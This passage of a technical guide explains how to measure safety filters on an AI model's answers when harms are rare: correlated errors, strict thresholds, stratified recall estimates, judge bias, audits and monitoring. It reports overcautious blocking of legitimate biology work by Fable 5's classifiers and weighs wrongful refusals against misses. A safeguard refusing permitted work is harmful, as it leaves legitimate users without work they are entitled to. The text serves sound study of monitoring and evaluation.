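When a harm is very rare, a filter's flag rate almost equals its false positive rate. If the harm occurs in 1 answer in 100,000 and recall is 90%, a flag rate of 0.05% means a false positive rate of 0.049%. The two rates can differ widely when the harm is more common. At a base rate of 0.1%, a filter with 90% recall would correctly flag 0.09% of traffic, and a filter that flags only 0.05% must miss at least half of the bad answers.

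A low flag rate therefore limits how many users the filter can wrongly block, but it doesn't measure how many bad answers the filter catches or the filter's precision. The 5,000 flags a day that the example assistant would get at this rate could all be false or, if the harm were common enough, all be correct.

### When error rates multiply

If two stages each have a false positive rate of 1%, it is tempting to conclude that only 0.01% of acceptable answers will get flagged by both. That is true only if their errors are independent, meaning that an acceptable answer which fools the first stage is no more likely than any other to fool the second. In general, the combined rate is

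f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

where f₁ and f₂ are the two false positive rates and ρ is the correlation between the two stages' errors on acceptable answers. The next table applies this to the example assistant at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. It assumes that each stage catches 90% of the bad answers it receives, so that 81 of the 100 are flagged by both.

| Correlation | Combined false positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
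|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 10,900 | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 30,700 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 | 0.08% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 produces eleven times as many false alarms as independence would. Some correlation is almost inevitable when both classifiers learn from the same data, because both tend to flag the same harmless inputs, such as a question about toxic chemicals. Repeated flags on one account are also correlated. A working chemist could easily collect five in a week by asking five similar questions, so five flags are not overwhelming evidence against a user.

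Misses can be correlated too. Watts and Sokol first predicted their system's failure rate by assuming that every bad answer was equally likely to win a checker's approval. For the password test, the prediction was 2.2%, but the actual rate was 3.2% because some bad answers won approval more easily than others. Allowing for those differences raised the prediction to 4.2%, which was too high but safer to plan around. On their other test, a mathematics problem, the simpler prediction was almost exactly right.

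The best way to reduce correlation is to use stages that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other. They also found that combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. They measured this on attempted attacks, so it is evidence about misses, not false alarms. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. A developer who cares about false alarms should run both stages on the same sample of acceptable answers and count how many both flag.

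### One strict threshold for the gravest harms

If a miss could be catastrophic, weighing misses against wrongful refusals can justify blocking an entire topic. Suppose one miss is as bad as a million wrongful refusals, so the filter blocks any answer whose chance of being bad is above one in a million. Answers about recipes may still fall below that threshold, but if 1 in 1,000 answers about advanced toxicology is bad, nearly every answer on that subject will be above it.

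Anthropic did something close to this with Fable 5, which launched with almost all biology queries blocked. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic and its tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. Harmless and harmful biology work can also be hard to tell apart. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

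This disrupted legitimate users' work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes harmless requests that triggered the classifiers and sessions that stopped mid-task. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. The disruption was also very uneven. Fewer than 5% of sessions were affected on average, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 handed over every task in one benchmark, ProgramBench, to the weaker model.

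A more basic objection is that nobody knows how much harm a catastrophic miss would do, so a developer can justify almost any threshold by assuming a large enough figure. It is more useful to compare the bad answers stopped by the last step towards strictness with the wrongful refusals it adds. For the example assistant, refusing the lowest band as well as the other two would stop 20 more bad answers a day but add 90,000 wrongful refusals, or 4,500 for each bad answer stopped. That seems defensible if the harm is workable poison instructions that people couldn't find elsewhere. It would be hard to defend for instructions that are already in any library, and absurd for invented citations. A strict threshold therefore needs a narrow definition of the harm, or it will cause just as many wrongful refusals to prevent much less serious harms.

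A filter that is strict at launch can also be loosened later. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, retrained it, and cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. It says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no figure for recall, so outsiders can't tell how much the change reduced protection. For Fable 5.1, released soon afterwards, Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity because the model was better at it, though with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

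Another way to refuse fewer good answers is to treat verified professionals separately, as Anthropic has begun to do for life scientists. Suppose the harm is ten times rarer among verified users of the example assistant, at 1 in a million answers. The share of bad answers in the middle band then falls from 0.3% to 0.03%, below the 0.1% threshold for refusal, so the filter can let those answers through. In the highest band the share falls from 3.8% to 0.4%, which is still above the threshold, so the filter should still refuse those answers. This holds only if verification keeps out people who mean harm, and those people have a strong reason to apply.

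## Checking a filter when almost nothing it sees is bad

A filter's precision is fairly easy to measure, because judges only have to label a random sample of what it flags. Recall is much harder to measure, because it depends on the bad answers the filter passed, which are scattered among millions of acceptable ones.

Suppose the developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than 1% of bad answers. By the rule of three, the filter would have to catch every one of about 300 bad answers. A single miss raises the number needed to about 475. To find 300 bad answers by random sampling, the judges would have to label about 6,000 answers at a base rate of 5%, 300,000 at 0.1%, and 30 million at 1 in 100,000. At two minutes per answer, labeling 30 million would take a million hours.

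Even a rough estimate of a filter's recall is hard to get from a random sample when bad answers are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 answers contains about 10 bad ones. If the filter flags nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 55% to 99.7%.

When bad outputs are rare, reporting a filter's accuracy would hide how many of them it misses. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, and Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the word should mean precision and recall. They built a simple keyword filter for news-site comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. It classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

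### Estimating recall from score bands

The workable way to measure the filter's recall is the stratified sampling used earlier for the base rate, with the filter's scores defining the strata. The judges label a random sample from each score band, including the bands the filter passed. Recall is the estimated number of bad answers above the threshold divided by the estimated number in all bands.

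At a base rate of 0.1%, the example filter catches 9,000 of the day's 10,000 bad answers. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 misses score just below the threshold and the other 200 are spread over the vast low-score band. The judges have 10,000 labels.

| Band | Answers | Labels | Bad answers found | Answers each label represents | Estimated bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 109,000 | 2,000 | 165 | 54 | 9,000 |
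| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 3,000 | 24 | 33 | 800 |
| Low scores | 9.79 million | 5,000 | 0 or 1 | 1,958 | 0 or 1,958 |

About nine times in ten, the judges find no bad answers in the low-score band, and the estimated recall is 9,000/9,800, or 92%. Otherwise they usually find one. That one answer counts as 1,958 bad answers in the estimate, more than twice the combined count for the 24 found in the band above, and the estimated recall drops to 77%. The filter's true recall is 90% in both cases.

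A confidence interval shows this fragility. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares several ways to calculate one for searches of legal documents. The recommended method adds half a positive and half a negative to the count in each part of the collection. A computer then draws thousands of plausible totals for each part, calculates recall each time, and reports the middle 95% of the results. For the example filter, this gives an interval of about 60% to 93% if the judges find no bad answers in the low-score band, and about 47% to 90% if they find one. The two intervals mostly overlap, although the recall estimates are 15 percentage points apart.

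If recall is reported without an interval, a developer can get a better-looking result by checking fewer answers. If the judges labelled only 500 low-scoring answers, 99% of the time they would find no bad ones and report a recall of 92%. The interval would then run from about 15% to 92%. Webber warns of this incentive when people evaluate their own searches, and also shows that small samples overstate recall on average. In one example, the true recall is 25%, but estimates from 100 labels on each side of the threshold average 31%.

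The textbook interval based on standard errors is also unreliable when bad outputs are rare. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube measures the share of videos that break its rules. When a sample contains too few rule-breaking videos from the low-risk band, both the estimate and its standard error come out too low, so the estimate looks more precise than it is. To compensate, YouTube uses an interval that adds artificial counts to each band.

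Liu also derives that the fraction of each band the judges label should be proportional to the square root of the band's rate of bad outputs. In the example, about 6,700 of the 8,000 labels below the threshold would go to the low-score band and 1,300 to the band above it. The developer doesn't know these rates in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample from each band and using the results to allocate the remaining labels. Five to ten bands are usually enough.

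How much this saves depends on how well the scores separate good outputs from bad ones. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), which describes a text classifier, reports a simulation in which taking 60 examples from each of ten score bands cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. Wei and colleagues needed 15% to 42% fewer labels to estimate how many personal attacks remained visible on six Reddit forums. Moderation had removed at most 10% to 84% of the attacks, depending on the forum. These are upper limits because the researchers had to assume that every removed comment was an attack.

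Sampling can also favour the answers within each band that look most likely to be errors, with the results weighted to correct for the uneven selection. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested this on six datasets in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. With 100 labels on images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, the method cut the mean squared error about ninefold compared with random sampling. On another set of digits, dropping the bands and using only the weights worked better. All of their classifiers made errors far more often than the example filter misses a rare harm.

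None of these methods can measure overall recall at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. The earlier stratified sample at that rate found 90 bad answers, but there could be up to about 6,100 more, so recall could be anywhere from under 2% to nearly 100%.

The developer can still measure recall on bad answers found some other way. Suppose a separate grader reads all the traffic, the judges confirm 90 of the bad answers it finds, and the filter had flagged 80 of those. The filter's recall on them is 89%, with an interval of about 80% to 95%. This probably overestimates its recall on all bad answers, because an answer subtle enough to get past the grader is likely to get past the filter too. The estimate is still far more informative than a random sample containing no bad answers, as long as the developer reports it as recall on what the grader can find.

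### What harder test sets measure

A set of adversarial or enriched examples supplies plenty of positives, but not in the proportions found in use. Suppose the filter catches 95% of bad answers that describe a harm plainly and 40% of those that describe it indirectly. If 5% of the bad answers in use are indirect, the filter's recall in use is 92%. On a test set where half the bad answers are indirect, its recall is 68%. A test set can also overstate recall. If the developer collected its positives from the filter's own flags, recall on them is 100% by construction.

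For the same reason, a change in the score on such a set may not match the change in performance in real use, as happened with OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts.

These sets are still the best way to answer some other questions, such as whether a failure the developer fixed has come back, how much work an attacker needs to get past the filter, and whether the filter recognises failure modes that haven't yet appeared in traffic. The developer should report recall separately for each failure mode, since a single average mostly reflects how many examples of each the test's writers happened to include. If the developer knows how common each mode is in use, it can weight the figures accordingly to estimate overall recall.

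### Judges miss what they rarely see

So far the judges have been infallible. Real judges make mistakes, and the rarity of bad answers changes which mistakes they make.

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the scans contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and breast cancer.

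Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, but don't reliably get worse at telling targets from other things. This change was not reliably smaller among professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than among novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be an overestimate. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, shorter work sessions would be a sensible precaution.

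The shift was larger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, which teaches them to expect nothing. Without feedback, people can shift the other way. In some sorting experiments, they broadened a category as its members became rarer. Judges who label an assistant's answers usually get little feedback, so they could drift either way. Nearly all of this research used images, so we can only infer that reading text has similar effects.

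False alarms by the judges distort a recall estimate even more than misses do. If the judges wrongly call 0.1% of acceptable answers bad, they will mislabel about five of the 5,000 answers from the low-score band. Each counts as 1,958 bad answers, so estimated recall falls from 92% to 46%. Several careful people should therefore read every answer from that band that the judges call bad before it is counted.

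Judges' misses partly cancel out in the recall estimate. If the judges miss 20% of bad answers in every band, the estimated number of bad answers is 20% too low both above and below the threshold, so the estimated recall doesn't change. More likely, the judges and the filter have trouble with the same subtle answers. The judges then miss a larger share of the bad answers that the filter missed, and the estimated recall is too high.

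### Voting, feedback and planted positives

Having several judges vote can increase the share of bad answers they miss. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) examines an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51% of those images on average, and the majority verdict of seven students missed even more. If each judge independently misses a share m of the bad answers, a majority of three misses m³ + 3m²(1 − m), which is larger than m when m is between one half and 1.

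For rare harms, sending an answer for closer reading if any judge calls it bad is better than relying on a majority vote. If each of three judges independently misses 30% of bad answers, a majority vote misses 22%, while sending on any answer that at least one judge flags misses 3%. The real gain will be smaller because judges tend to miss the same answers. A language model can serve as one of the judges. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) proposes having a model rate the same content as a person, then calling in more people when the model confidently disagrees.

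Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images. Participants got feedback on the third of the images that had known answers. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels for every group, but in the images with known answers the share was 20% for some groups and 50% for others. The higher share led to fewer misses and more false alarms, even though the share in the images that needed labels was the same.

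Asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no helped too. When 20% of the cells with known answers were cancerous, combined yes-or-no labels from nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When the researchers collected probabilities and recalibrated them against the known answers, the combined labels missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. Image classifiers trained on those labels also missed the fewest cancerous cells. Most filters face a rate much lower than 20%, so the size of the improvement may not carry over.

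Another remedy is to plant known positives in the queue. Many countries require airport scanners to do this by adding images of weapons to the scans of passengers' bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the real displays. Adding 50 displays with a known T, each followed by feedback, helped students find more of the Ts in the real displays without increasing false alarms.

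The benefit didn't extend to other targets. When students looked for both T and O but the planted displays contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. A developer checking for 20 failure modes should therefore plant examples of all 20, including subtle ones, and can't expect planting to help with a mode that nobody has discovered.

Other evidence on planting is less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but these also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Planting is still worth doing even if it never improves the judges' attention, because it is the only direct measure of what they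 miss.

In the worked example, the developer should shuffle all three bands into one queue and hide the scores. About 1.9% of that queue is bad, whereas judges who read only the low-score band would see almost no bad answers. Planting another 500 known bad answers raises the share to 6.6%. If the judges catch 400 of those 500, they are missing about 20% of bad answers, and the developer can see which failure modes they miss.

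### Auditing the labels

Planted answers test the judges on examples chosen in advance. In an audit, more experienced people relabel part of the judges' ordinary work. If they choose that part at random, they learn almost nothing about how well the judges catch a rare harm. Self-harm appeared in 0.04% of OpenAI's sampled prompts. At that rate, a judge who never marked anything as self-harm would agree with a perfect auditor 99.96% of the time.

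Markov and colleagues at OpenAI therefore drew two samples of 10 items in each of their eight categories. One contained items that annotators had labelled as bad, to expose false alarms. The other contained items that the model gave a probability above 50% of being bad, to expose bad items that annotators had passed. Auditors labelled all 20 items, and the team calculated the annotators' F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, for each category. The team used these scores to identify which categories needed clearer instructions or more training. They also met regularly with annotators to discuss ambiguous cases, and rewrote the instructions afterwards.

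Each audit uses only 160 labels, but the samples are too small to support firm conclusions about any one category. If auditors agree with 8 of 10 labels, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the developer should pool several audits before judging an individual annotator. The sample of high-scoring items also can't reveal bad answers that both the annotator and the model missed, so the audit probably overstates recall. Adding a few planted bad answers that the model is known to score low would partly fix this.

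### What blocking hides

A filter that blocks answers removes much of the evidence about its own mistakes. Users see only the answers it lets through, so every bad answer they report is one the filter missed. They can't show that a blocked answer was harmless, because they haven't read it. A developer who relies on complaints will therefore hear about some of the misses and very few of the false alarms.

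For most harms, the developer can find out whether blocked answers were bad by storing them securely and having the judges label a random sample. If the filter silently replaces a rejected draft, it should store that draft too. This works when the harm is visible in the text, as with poison instructions, but not when the label depends on what would have happened next, such as whether a reply would have calmed a distressed user. The developer could let a small random share of flagged answers through to find out, but that is defensible only when one bad answer does little damage.

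Labels that come only from flags also distort the next version of the filter. At a base rate of 0.1%, about 8% of the example filter's flags are bad answers, and they include none of the 1,000 bad answers it misses each day. A new filter trained only on these flags learns to tell real alarms from false ones, but its training data contain no misses and no ordinary answers about recipes. If it replaces the old filter, the developer can't predict how it will behave on the 99% of traffic that the old filter didn't flag. The random share of each labelling batch prevents this, as long as the developer draws it before the filter acts.

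Unfinished labels cause a similar bias. Reviewers often start with the highest scores, so the answers still unlabeled at the end of the day are mostly low-scoring. Liu recommends calculating the share of bad answers within each score band from the completed labels. But if bad answers take longer to confirm, the unfinished ones are more likely to be bad even within a band. No formula can correct for that, so the developer has to wait until few labels are missing.

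### When to measure again

A measurement of recall or the base rate describes the traffic on the day the developer sampled it. A new model can change both. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4, the production rates of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Users change as well, and hostile ones look for whatever the filter misses. A new policy can change the base rate by redefining what counts as bad, even if the answers stay the same. To separate the effect of the new definition from a change in the answers, the judges can label one old sample under both definitions.

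*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year to estimate what share of views went to content that broke each policy. The system samples posts in proportion to their views and their risk scores, has a language model label them, and weights the results to produce the estimates. The risk scores come from the models that enforce the policies, but they affect only which posts enter the sample, so the estimates stay comparable when enforcement thresholds change. People check a random sample of the labels, and the team periodically renews its set of known answers in case the language model or the content has drifted. When the team updates the risk scores, it runs the old and new versions side by side and checks that the estimates agree.

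The system alerts a person on call if a rate shifts from one week to the next by more than the smallest change the sample can detect. The rates are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well this works for the rarest policies. The team found that the rates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is a good reason not to use reports to measure how common a harm is.

The developer of the example assistant could watch these signals:

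| Signal | What a change may mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers flagged | The model or its users have changed | Barely responds to very rare harms |
| Share of sampled flags that are bad | The base rate or the false positive rate has changed | Says nothing about misses |
| Bad answers found just below the threshold | Recall has fallen | Leaves out misses with low scores |
| User reports | A new failure mode has appeared | Poor guide to how common it is |
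| Judges' results on planted answers | The judges have drifted | Covers only known failure modes |

The share of answers flagged can be tracked without labels, but it is less informative than it seems. If the base rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the example filter's flags would rise by about 8%. If it doubled from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, the filter would flag about 90 more answers a day on top of 100,000, which is well within ordinary daily variation. Judges who read every answer in the highest score band each day would easily notice this second change, because they would find about 80 bad answers there instead of 40.

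The developer also needs to tell real changes from chance. If two periods of equal length are sampled the same way and each yields about k bad answers, a difference of more than about 2.8/√k times the count is unlikely to be chance. That threshold is 28% of the count for 100 bad answers and 89% for 10. Weighted samples need a wider margin.

A reasonable rule is to repeat the full measurement after every new model, retrained filter, policy change or large shift in who uses the assistant, and whenever a signal moves by more than chance would explain. Otherwise, the developer should repeat it about every three months, because a new failure mode that the filter scores low may not affect any of the signals.
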